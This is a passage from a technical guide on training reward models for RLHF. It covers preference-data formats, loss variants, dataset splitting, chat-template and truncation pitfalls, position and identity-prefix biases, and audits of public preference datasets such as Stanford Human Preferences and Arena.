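OpenAI's earlier work used two other formats. In its 2019 experiments on style and summarisation, labellers picked the best of four responses, which corresponds to the first stage of a Plackett-Luce ranking. Its 2020 summarisation project used comparisons between two summaries of the same text. Some later projects adopted InstructGPT's longer rankings. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) names one, ALMoST, which, like InstructGPT, trained on all the pairs from a ranking.

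Anthropic and Meta asked people to choose between two candidate next turns, rather than rank a larger set of responses as OpenAI did. NVIDIA also used pairs for the dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), but had three to five annotators label each one. Ranking more responses per prompt exposes the reward model to a wider range of responses, while collecting more labels per pair shows which preferences other people share.

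| Project | What annotators or AI raters judged | Pairs per prompt | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Best of four responses | None; one choice among four | Not used |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Two summaries | One per comparison | Not used in the loss |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking of four to nine responses | 6 to 36 | Not used in the loss |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Two next turns | One per turn | Collected, but absent from the released pairs |
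| Llama 2, 2023 | Two responses | One | Margin |
| *UltraFeedback*, 2023 | Ratings of four responses | Up to 6 | Margin |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024 | Two responses | One | Margin and scaling tested |

The two-response format has remained common. NVIDIA kept it, along with graded preferences, for its HelpSteer3 dataset in 2025. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from the same year, was trained on 26 million pairs with the ordinary pairwise loss.

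### Epochs and caps

*UltraFeedback* (2023) trained its 13-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch, with 512 pairs per batch. Lambert presents a single epoch as the usual practice rather than as an experimental result. The best length of training probably depends on the dataset's size and how noisy its labels are.

The number of times the model sees each response in one epoch also depends on how the data is paired and shuffled. With one pair per prompt, the model sees each response once. With four responses per prompt and all six pairs shuffled separately, it sees each response three times. A developer who moves from single pairs to rankings of four, without grouping the pairs from each prompt, therefore triples how often the model sees each response without changing the epoch setting.

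Training can be worth continuing after validation loss starts to rise. In InstructGPT's first stage, which trained the language model on labellers' demonstrations, validation loss rose after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 because longer training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. The corresponding test for a reward model would be the quality of a policy trained against it.

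Uneven groups also cause a problem in data taken from websites. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset builds its pairs from comments on Reddit posts, and a few popular posts supply a large share of them. A post with 20 comments yields up to 190 pairs, compared with one for a post with two comments. The dataset's documentation suggests limiting the pairs taken from each post so that the model doesn't overfit to the popular ones, but it reports no experiment testing this.

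Capping the number of comparisons per post and dividing the loss by the number of pairs, as InstructGPT does, both limit the influence of a popular post. With a cap of five, a post with 190 comparisons still counts five times as much as a post with one, and 185 comparisons go unused. Division gives both posts the same weight and keeps every comparison, but all of a post's pairs must be in one batch element to prevent repeated updates. A post with hundreds of comments may not fit, so the cap is the simpler choice.

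### Preference strength and margins

When annotators say how much better a response is, the developer can use their answer in two ways. Let d be the score difference and m the strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Llama 2's method subtracts a margin inside the logistic function, while Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the whole loss by the strength:

margin loss = −ln σ(d − m)

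scaled loss = −m · ln σ(d)

For a pair with d = 1 and m = 3, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13, and the scaled loss is 0.94. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair three times in one update.

The margin also changes what the scores mean. If one response wins 73% of the time, the ordinary loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.0. When every vote has a strength of 1, the scaled loss is also lowest there, but the margin loss is lowest at 1.65. The scores then no longer match the observed probabilities, and a policy trained with an unchanged drift penalty will respond more strongly to the same preference.

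Wang and colleagues tested all three losses on the same data and model, tuning the learning rate for each. They started either from an ordinary language model or from one already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better response, averaged over four categories. Arena Hard compares answers from policies, which they trained with the version of direct preference optimisation that matches each loss.

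| Loss | RewardBench, ordinary start | RewardBench, ratings start | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

Scaling did better than margins in this published ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method and keeps the rest. With the ordinary starting point, scaling raised accuracy on difficult chat pairs from 80.3% to 83.5% but lowered it on mathematics and code from 97.9% to 96.0%. The differences on Arena Hard are far smaller than its margin of error of nearly three points, so the experiment gives no good evidence that using preference strength produced a better policy.

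The preference strengths also had unusually little noise. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar annotations and dropped the 10% of tasks where even these differed widely. They also excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. A statistical measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 for the raw labels to 0.88. A developer with one annotator per pair would have much noisier strengths, and both methods give the most emphasis to the pairs the annotator marked most strongly.

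*UltraFeedback* took its margin from the difference between two separately assigned ratings. This method misses any preference between responses with equal ratings. In NVIDIA's data, annotators consistently favoured one response in 45.5% of equally rated pairs. Wang and colleagues say that reward models trained on pairs converted from ratings did comparatively poorly in their early experiments, but they give no scores.

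Developers who keep ties need another loss. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* describes how Nakano and colleagues averaged the losses for the two possible winners. At a score difference of 1.0, that average is (0.31 + 1.31) / 2 = 0.81. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal, so training on a tie moves the two responses' scores closer together.

### Splitting by prompt or conversation

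Related pairs can also inflate test accuracy when they are split between the training and test sets. Suppose a developer holds out a random 10% of all pairs from rankings of nine responses. Each response in a held-out pair also appears in seven other pairs, most of which remain in the training data. The reward model can then do well on the test by memorizing which responses usually won. If the held-out pair is A and C, the training data may even include A over B and B over C, which together imply A over C.

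Conversations leak labels more directly, because the winning reply from one turn appears in the next turn's prompt. If the later turn is in the training set and the earlier one is in the test set, the model will have trained on a prompt that contains the winning reply but not the losing one. All turns of a conversation should go in the same split, as should all responses to a prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by user, so no one's prompts appeared in both the training set and the validation or test sets. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. These steps guard against small variations of one user's request appearing in both training and evaluation data, which a split by exact prompt would miss.

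A test on new prompts can still be easy for a reward model if the responses come from language models it saw in training. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on responses from 17 language models and tested them on unseen prompts. The correlation between one reward model's rankings and the reference rankings was 0.705 when the responses came from the same 17 models and 0.587 when they came from four others. The lower figure is more relevant to reinforcement learning because a policy's style changes during training.

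### Sum-to-zero regularisation

Even when comparisons are grouped by prompt, all of a prompt's scores can shift by an arbitrary constant without affecting the comparisons. InstructGPT's developers removed only one overall constant, by shifting all scores by the same amount so that labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

Hong and colleagues instead add a penalty during training, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation:

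loss = ordinary pairwise loss + λ · (mean score of all responses in the batch)²

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. In the earlier batch of tablecloth replies (2.0 and 1.0) and sonnets (1.5 and 0.5), the mean is 1.25 and its square is 1.56. Adding 5 to both tablecloth scores raises the mean to 3.75 and its square to 14.06, although the pairwise loss stays the same. Subtracting the mean from every score would remove the penalty.

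Tablecloth scores of 5.5 and 4.5 and sonnet scores of −4.5 and −5.5 also average zero, because opposite shifts can cancel within one batch. But the next batch will combine different prompts, so the shifts may not cancel there. Averaged over random batches of B pairs, the penalty equals the square of the overall mean plus 1/B times the variance of the pairs' midpoints. It therefore discourages differences in average score between prompts, though only weakly in large batches, and doesn't directly limit the gap within a pair. The penalty sets the free constants by convention and adds no information about how responses to different prompts compare.

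Hong and colleagues instead argue that the ordinary loss lets the sizes of the model's internal vectors spread out, which makes its scores unreliable on new data, and that their penalty restrains responses with extreme scores. Their formula for the penalty's gradient depends on each response's own score, but differentiating the penalty as printed gives one that depends on the batch mean and is the same for every response. The spread of vector sizes did shrink in their experiments, but their explanation, as written, doesn't account for it.

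They also tried a loss that pushes the score of every chosen response above zero and the score of every rejected response below it. Reward models trained with this loss were consistently less accurate than those trained with the ordinary loss. It treats every chosen response as good, although the label only means that the response was preferred to the one it was paired with.

In tests where another reward model supplied the correct preferences, the sum-to-zero penalty gave the best agreement on new prompts and on responses from new models. Hong and colleagues then trained larger reward models on a public Skywork dataset and measured their accuracy on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the better response is written in a plainer style than the worse one, and in its easy pairs the reverse is true.

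| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The first row is Skywork's released model, which Hong and colleagues didn't retrain, so other training differences could affect that comparison. In the remaining rows, which avoid this problem, increasing λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 raises accuracy by 7.8 points on hard pairs and lowers it by 5.5 on easy ones, while overall accuracy hardly changes. The penalty seems to make the reward model rely less on elaborate style, which helps when the wrong answer is more elaborate and hurts when the right answer is.

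Policies trained against these reward models showed a similar pattern. With Skywork's model, a small language model averaged 2,180 characters per answer and won 8.41% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length. With the penalty at λ = 0.001, the average fell to 1,337 characters and the win rate was 9.02%. The paper reports this as a "7% increase", which is a relative figure; the absolute increase is 0.6 percentage points. The drop in length is clearer than the gain in win rate, but some of it may come from other differences in training, because the baseline is again Skywork's released model.

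## Developers' reports: formatting comparisons for the model

A labeller reads two responses on a screen, but the reward model receives tokens that the developer's software builds from the stored record. The software adds markers, may cut text off, and sets the position where the model produces its score. Any of these steps can create a difference between the two responses that the labeller never saw, or remove the difference that decided the labeller's choice.

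### From the stored record to the score

TRL, an open training library from Hugging Face, accepts a plain-text preference pair with three fields. The tablecloth comparison could look like this:

```
{"prompt": "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?",
 "chosen": " Harden it with ice, scrape it off, then iron the rest through paper.",
 "rejected": " Use a hot wash."}
```

According to TRL's reward-trainer documentation, the library joins the prompt to each response and then splits the text into tokens. Chat data usually has a second format, in which each field holds a list of messages and each message has a role, such as user or assistant. TRL then applies a chat template, which Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* describes as a snippet of code that turns messages into the text format a model was trained on. The result is two sequences:

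| Part of the sequence | Content | Same for both responses? |
|---|---|---|
| System message | General instructions, if there are any | Yes |
| History | The wax question and any earlier turns, with role markers | Yes |
| Opening marker | Start of the assistant's turn | Yes |
| Response | Ice and iron, or hot wash | No |
| End token | End of the response | Yes, unless the software cuts it off |

The example code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes the score at the last token before any padding, which is normally the end token. Padding is filler that makes all sequences in a batch equally long. The network reads from left to right, so only its state at the end can reflect the whole response. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an older model, produces five scores at the same position, including one for correctness and one for verbosity.

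Which token the score is read from matters less than using the same one every time. Qwen2's template puts a line break after the end marker, so the line break is the last token. TRL uses the end token as padding when a model has no padding token. Code that finds the end of a response by skipping every padding token would also skip the real end token and read the score one position early. Lambert's code avoids this by keeping a separate record of which tokens are padding.

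TRL also accepts records without a prompt field, in which the chosen and rejected fields each contain the full conversation. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* recommends a separate prompt field for preference data in general, but its table of trainers recommends the form without one for reward models. It reports no tests of either format. If a script trims or edits the prompt in only one of the two fields, the responses are compared under slightly different prompts. An easy way to catch this error is to check that both sequences are identical up to the first token of the response.

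### Templates that reveal the source

Templates differ between model families. Qwen2's adds a default system message when the conversation has none, while Phi-3's does not in Hugging Face's example. If a developer combines a dataset stored as messages with one stored as text that already contains another model's markers, the reward model can use the markers to distinguish pairs from the two datasets.

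In a same-prompt comparison, both responses carry the same markers, which work like a domain label: a bonus for one dataset cancels, but a separate taste for length can remain. The policy's responses will probably all arrive in one template, and the reward model would then apply one dataset's taste to every prompt. In a cross-prompt comparison, the markers themselves can predict the winner. (Some developers name the domain in the system prompt on purpose, which is a different technique.)

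Formatting that differs within a pair does more damage. If separate scripts prepare the chosen and rejected responses, and only the script for the chosen ones adds an end token, the reward model can order every pair correctly by detecting that token. A space missing from the start of the responses on only one side would have the same effect.

The remedy is to store messages and render them all with one template. Hugging Face recommends converting datasets before applying the template, for consistency, but does not report how this affects reward models. The argument for a single template therefore rests on the mechanism by which formatting can leak the labels. A developer can test a dataset for this by training a small classifier on the markers, spaces and end tokens alone. If the classifier predicts the labels better than chance, the formatting has leaked them.

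When models write out their reasoning, developers also need to check that the reward model's input contains the same reasoning the labeller saw. Qwen3's original template includes or omits a response's reasoning depending on where the message falls in the conversation, so the input may contain more or less reasoning than the labeller saw.

### Responses that exceed the length limit

Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens, the prompt and its markers take 100, and the two responses take 700 and 1,300, including their end tokens. The full sequences are 800 and 1,400 tokens long, so only the second exceeds the limit.

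| Rule | Shorter response | Longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the end | Complete | Prompt and first 900 tokens of the response |
| Cut the start | Complete | Last 1,000 tokens of the response, without the prompt |
| Drop the pair | Absent | Absent |
| Raise the limit to 1,400 | Complete | Complete |

Cutting the end removes the longer response's last 400 tokens. If that response won because of its conclusion, the reward model is trained on the label without seeing the text that earned it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns of this loss in its truncation advice. Cutting the end also removes the end token, so a missing end token marks every response that was over the limit. If longer responses usually win in the dataset, the reward model can learn to favour responses without an end token. A policy that writes until it reaches its own output limit also produces such responses, so it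 could be rewarded for failing to finish.

Cutting the start keeps the conclusion and the end token but removes the whole prompt and the first 300 tokens of the response. The reward model then scores one response with its question and the other without it, so the prompt's contribution no longer cancels. EasyDeL, another open library, has a truncation mode called "keep_end". If a conversation is too long, a safer version of this rule would remove the same early turns from both sequences, so they still share a prompt.

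TRL avoids both problems by dropping a pair if either sequence, including the prompt, exceeds the limit (1,024 tokens by default). EasyDeL has a similar filter. The remaining pairs are complete, but the filter changes the mix of pairs. If each response has an independent 20% chance of putting its sequence over the limit, 64% of pairs survive and 32% are dropped because only one sequence is too long. Those dropped pairs show most directly whether annotators preferred a very long response to a shorter one.

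The filter can also change the mix of domains. Suppose half the pairs are chat and half are code, and 5% of chat responses and 40% of code responses are too long. About 90% of the chat pairs survive but only 36% of the code pairs, so chat makes up 71% of the remaining pairs. In the earlier example with fiction and code, changing the mix alone changed the weight on length. The filter is also more likely to remove later turns of a conversation, because their prompts contain more history.

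Setting the length limit above nearly every sequence avoids most of this but uses more memory. If there isn't enough memory, the developer should count the dropped pairs by domain and by whether the longer response won. These recommendations are based on the mechanism and the arithmetic. TRL's documentation describes the filter as a setting and reports no experiment comparing it with truncation. Even an otherwise harmless filter leaves the reward model without training examples above the limit, so its scores for longer responses from a policy are extrapolations.

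### Separate inputs or one shared input

When a reward model scores each response separately, the order of the pair doesn't affect the scores. *GRAM* (2025) describes the alternative, in which a language model takes the prompt and both responses as one input and predicts a token that indicates the better response. The model can then compare the responses directly, but their order can also affect its prediction.

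If the software always labels the chosen response A, the network can bring its loss to zero by always answering A. Even when the chosen response comes first in only 60% of pairs, position alone lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.673. Putting the responses in random order for the model removes this advantage, but it doesn't correct for labellers who tend to pick the response on the left of the screen, because their bias is already in the labels. The developer has to randomise the order on the screen as well.

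Randomising response order in the training data may not prevent position bias, because the pretrained model can already be biased. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports that starting from pretrained weights often makes a reward model favour one position. Its remedy is to train on every pair in both orders and add a loss that encourages the same judgement in each. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), the reward model at first favoured the second response. Reinforcement learning moved its average preference for that position towards 50%, but the preference kept varying between batches until the developers added a weighting to counter position bias.

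The order of the responses can change a pairwise model's score substantially. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) evaluated several pairwise models with the responses in the original order, in reverse and in random order. RRM-7B scored 75.8 on an instruction-following test in one order and 29.6 in another. Those scores average 52.7, close to the 50 that guessing would give on pairs. Another model's score on a different test moved from 81.8 to 69.9. The paper's own model was much more stable, and its developers randomised the order during reinforcement learning. But that model also judges responses against written criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomising.

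These results support testing any pairwise reward model with the two responses in both orders. Averaging the two outputs removes a constant preference for one position, but the developer has to run the model twice.

A shared input also makes it harder to score a single response during policy training. *GRAM* generates a reference response and compares the new response with it, so the score depends partly on how good the reference is.

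### Llama 3's packed rows

For Llama 3, Meta had three ranked responses to some prompts: an edited version of the chosen response, the chosen response itself and the rejected one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes putting the prompt and all its responses into one row, with the responses in random order, instead of repeating the prompt for each response. A batch element can instead hold a prompt's responses in separate rows.

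Packing saves the most tokens when the prompt is long. With a 2,000-token prompt and three 300-token responses, separate rows contain 6,900 tokens in total and a packed row contains 2,900. But the packed row is longer than any of the separate rows, so it reaches a length limit sooner.

Meta calls packing an approximation to scoring responses in separate rows. With ordinary left-to-right reading, the network has access to earlier responses when it scores a later one, so they may affect the later score. As in a pairwise input, shuffling matters because the edited response's position would reveal its rank if it always came last.

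Meta reports that packing made training more efficient in its ablations without reducing accuracy, but the paper gives no figures for this. Accuracy on packed rows also wouldn't show whether the reward model works as well when it scores a policy's response alone. In a row of three, two of the responses follow another response, which never happens when a response is scored alone. The more recent results on position bias are for models that pick the better response, so they don't contradict Meta's finding, but they are a good reason to test a packed reward model on single responses before using it.

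### Identity prefixes

A few words at the start of a response can also change its score. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short identity statements to responses and measured the effect on reward models. The gender prefixes were "I am a woman." and "I am a man." The race prefixes were "I am black.", "I am white." and "I am hispanic." Each set also included an empty prefix.

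The developers' reward models read both responses in one input. The software built the input twice, once with the responses in each order, and used the difference between the two scores as the preference. Reversing the responses only changes the sign of that difference, so a constant bonus for the first position cancels out.

The first test compared a response with itself under two different prefixes, so the win rate should be 50%. The second added different prefixes to the better and worse responses of an ordinary pair and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on Reddit's legal-advice forum, where upvotes supply the preferences. Its accuracy without prefixes was 79.05%.

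| First prefix vs second | First wins, same response | Accuracy change, first on better response | Accuracy change, first on worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman vs none | 98.8% | +9.0 points | −18.0 points |
| Man vs none | 93.0% | +1.6 | −3.7 |
| Woman vs man | 90.5% | +5.8 | −9.2 |
| Black vs none | 99.4% | +8.0 | −15.2 |
| Hispanic vs none | 94.7% | +7.3 | −11.6 |
| White vs none | 90.6% | +0.8 | −4.7 |
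| Black vs white | 79.4% | +7.2 | −10.2 |

The win rates exaggerate the strength of the preference because, when the responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny score difference decides the winner. "I am a man." beat no prefix 93% of the time but lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points when added to the worse response. The woman prefix had a much larger effect. When both responses had the same prefix, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

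Kumar and colleagues found similar patterns with seven pretrained models and four Reddit forums. On a human-resources forum, putting the man prefix on the better response and the woman prefix on the worse one reduced the Llama 2 model's accuracy to 47.08%, below chance. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, whose responses came from language models, the reward models instead scored responses without a prefix higher than those with either gender prefix. Accuracy changed by around 10% on average on the full dataset and by much less on its harmlessness subset.

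Before preference training, the pretrained models had different preferences among the prefixes. After training on the Reddit data, they all favoured the woman prefix and mostly favoured the black one. This is good evidence that the bias came largely from the data, but doesn't show which feature of the data caused it. On Reddit, a comment that opens with a personal statement may come from someone with relevant experience. The study had no neutral prefix, such as "I am a person.", so comparisons with an empty prefix can't separate the effect of identity from the effect of any personal opening. The comparison between woman and man avoids this problem.

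To reduce the bias, Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training pair and gave each copy a random pair of prefixes while keeping the original label, so that the prefix was unrelated to the label. The changes in accuracy became much smaller, while accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same. Preferences between the non-empty prefixes fell close to zero. Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, and vice versa, though by less than training with the matching set did.

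The augmented models did develop a marked preference for no prefix. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a better ability to recognise irrelevant text, but training on random prefixes with unchanged labels should have made the models indifferent to prefixes, so the preference remains unexplained. Of the formatting remedies described here, this one was tested most directly, but only on one 7-billion-parameter model. Kumar and colleagues also didn't train a policy to see whether the reward model's bias, or its reduction, carried over.

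## Dataset audits: how length and domain appear in preference data

Developers who reuse a public preference dataset inherit its collectors' choices. An audit measures the results of those choices by checking which features differ between the two responses in a pair and which of those features correlate with being chosen. The most widely used datasets differ in where their prompts came from, who or what wrote the responses, and who judged them.

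| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Annotators' live chats with a language model | Language models of one family | Individual annotators |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Posts in 18 Reddit communities | Reddit comments | Readers' votes |
| UltraFeedback | Existing instruction datasets | Several language models | A language model's ratings |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Mostly chats that ChatGPT users had shared | Language models | Three to five annotators per pair |
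| Skywork v0.2 | Other preference datasets, including HelpSteer2 | Mostly language models | People or models, depending on the source |
| Arena releases | Visitors' own questions | Two different language models | The visitor's vote |

Lambert describes a simple way to turn ratings like UltraFeedback's into pairs, which matches the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. This method never pairs two middling answers. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Audits therefore describe public datasets, which may not resemble what leading developers train on.

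The simplest audit for length is to compute the share of pairs in which the longer response won. This share is hard to interpret because a data-collection rule can raise it even when judges ignore length.

### Forum votes

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments. Its labels come from each comment's score, which is upvotes minus downvotes plus one. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the dataset includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later.

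This rule removes one confound but can create another. Suppose voters ignore length, but long comments take more time to write, so the longer comment is posted later in 60% of pairs. The rule keeps only the pairs that the later comment won. The longer comment is therefore chosen in 60% of the remaining pairs, although length influenced no vote. Phrases such as "the other answers here" could predict the label in the same way, because they mark a comment as late. The dataset records the time gap for each pair, so a developer can check for both effects.

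Voters also see the current score, and a high score attracts more votes. In the discussion *Is sorting method considered during data collection?* on the dataset's page, one of its creators cites an estimate that this herding effect can be as large as 25% to 32%. Reddit also shows highly rated comments first by default. The creator argues that a later comment that ends up ahead must have overcome these advantages, so the direction of the preference is still valid. The size of the lead is less reliable because the first few voters decide which comment gets these advantages.

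Stanford suggests keeping only pairs with a large score gap, such as those where the winner has at least twice the loser's score. A model trained on such pairs from a cooking community, with at most five pairs per post, outperformed one trained on more data when tested on pairs with score ratios below 3.5.

Preferences also vary by community. AskHistorians, for example, expects citations, which most other communities don't. Cooking and baking communities supply a quarter of all pairs and AskHistorians less than 1%, so a reward model trained on the whole dataset learns far more about what cooks upvote than about what AskHistorians readers upvote. Stanford warns that a model trained on one community does poorly on an unrelated one. Even when a model was trained on all 18, its accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% across communities. Scores also rise with a community's traffic, so cross-prompt comparisons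 built from raw scores would partly measure how busy each community was.

HH-RLHF's annotators were asked to judge either helpfulness or harmlessness, while Arena's visitors vote by whatever standard they like. When a developer merges such datasets, the label "chosen" therefore has several meanings.

### Size, noise and similarity

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) was an early attempt to compare preference datasets systematically. The researchers trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, an Arena release and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and measured three properties of each dataset.

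Reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gained the most from more data on that dataset's held-out pairs, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. On RewardBench, which covers several domains, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Whatever the sample size, models trained on UltraFeedback did best on chat, those trained on HH-RLHF on reasoning, and those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, so a dataset's domain could matter more than its size.

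Shen and colleagues reversed a random share of the labels to measure how well the models tolerate noise. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Because guessing scores 50%, keeping 79% can leave a model only slightly better than chance. For example, a model that started at 70% accuracy would fall to about 55%.

Randomly reversing labels mostly shrinks the score differences between responses without changing which one scores higher. If people prefer a response 90% of the time, reversing 30% of the labels lowers the observed rate to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. The better response still wins more often, but the score difference that fits the votes drops from 2.20 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern, with predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5 as noise increased. Their test doesn't show that length bias is harmless, though,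 because annotators who favour padding make errors that consistently favour longer responses.

The remaining measurement was the similarity between the two responses in each pair, calculated from text embeddings. HH-RLHF, whose responses came from one family of models, had many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones. A similarity score also doesn't show how two responses differ, which a developer worried about length or tone needs to know.

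### Features that win in one dataset and lose in another

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find those features without choosing them in advance. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the difference between the two lists represents how the responses in a pair differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, learns 32 recurring differences for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model then reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs.

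Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the win rate. It holds the difference in word count constant because Singhal and colleagues, among others, had shown that length predicts the label in many datasets. Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions.

Some findings don't depend on the labels. PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets about values, gave their annotators the same instruction. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model refuses. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in topic and recommendations. Labels can't reveal a preference about a feature if the paired responses never differ on it, so it's useful for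 developers to check how paired responses differ before paying for annotation.

Once the labels come in, the same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets:

| Feature of the response | More often chosen in | Less often chosen in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
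| Refusal of a harmful request | HH-RLHF | Arena |

Preferences can differ greatly between datasets. In Arena data, refusing the user's request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, while in HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Direct answers and structured formatting did well across the datasets, but not with every annotator. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs.

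The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their annotators, so these contrasts don't show that Reddit users and Anthropic's annotators would disagree about the same pair. A joke may suit one set of questions better than another. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In the examples that Movva and colleagues inspected, the user had asked for something else, such as an outfit for a formal event. A reward model could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even when the user asks about it.

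Movva and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns the preferences the audit found. A model trained on Arena data scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on the other parts. This is good evidence that the original votes on those pairs had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers.

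The features recovered 93% of a reward model's improvement over guessing in Arena data, but only 30% in HH-RLHF. Adding the prompt to the embeddings barely improved prediction on average. This may not mean that the labels mostly reflect artefacts, because responses often reveal their prompts. For example, an answer that opens with "For a trip to Rome under $1000" contains most of the question.

### Arena's style control

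Arena ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. If visitors favour long or heavily formatted answers, models that write that way rise in the ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, added terms for style to the regression:

P(A preferred) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two language models, and each z is the difference between their responses in length, lists, headers or bold text. The γ coefficients measure how much each difference affects the vote. For length, LMSYS first divided the difference in tokens by the total for both responses. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalised the z values so that the coefficients could be compared.

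| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit longer than its rival wins 56% of the time when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters once the regression includes length, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer. When the regression included all the terms, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

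Movva and colleagues found a larger effect of formatting in Arena data, where it raised the win rate by 19 points with length held constant. Their sample included later votes and left out questions with objective answers. Their regression also didn't control for the models' strengths, so the estimated effect of formatting could include the general quality of models that format heavily.

Including those strengths makes style control more informative than a plain count of how often the longer answer wins. If a model always writes long, excellent answers, its β accounts for them, and the length coefficient is estimated from cases where its answers are longer or shorter than usual against a given rival. But an answer may be longer than usual because it contains something useful, such as worked reasoning, which LMSYS notes can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. The regression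 would then count part of that benefit as style and underrate models that show their reasoning.

Style control, like any audit of recorded choices, can't separate a preference for length itself from a preference for what longer answers contain, however many votes Arena collects. Controlling for more features helps only if someone has measured the right ones. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also controls for the number of emojis and how positive the response sounds, but Arena still calls the analysis observational. LMSYS had proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of length and formatting directly.

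Part of Community Alignment includes annotators' explanations of their choices, which offer some further evidence. Of these explanations, 60.4% mentioned at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. One annotator chose a cycling route because the list format made it easier to follow. The formatting itself was useful in that case, although people don't always explain their choices accurately.

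### Rewriting responses to isolate a feature

Another way to separate length from content is to change one and keep the other fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature, taking the length, structure and jargon questions from Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about language-processing research.

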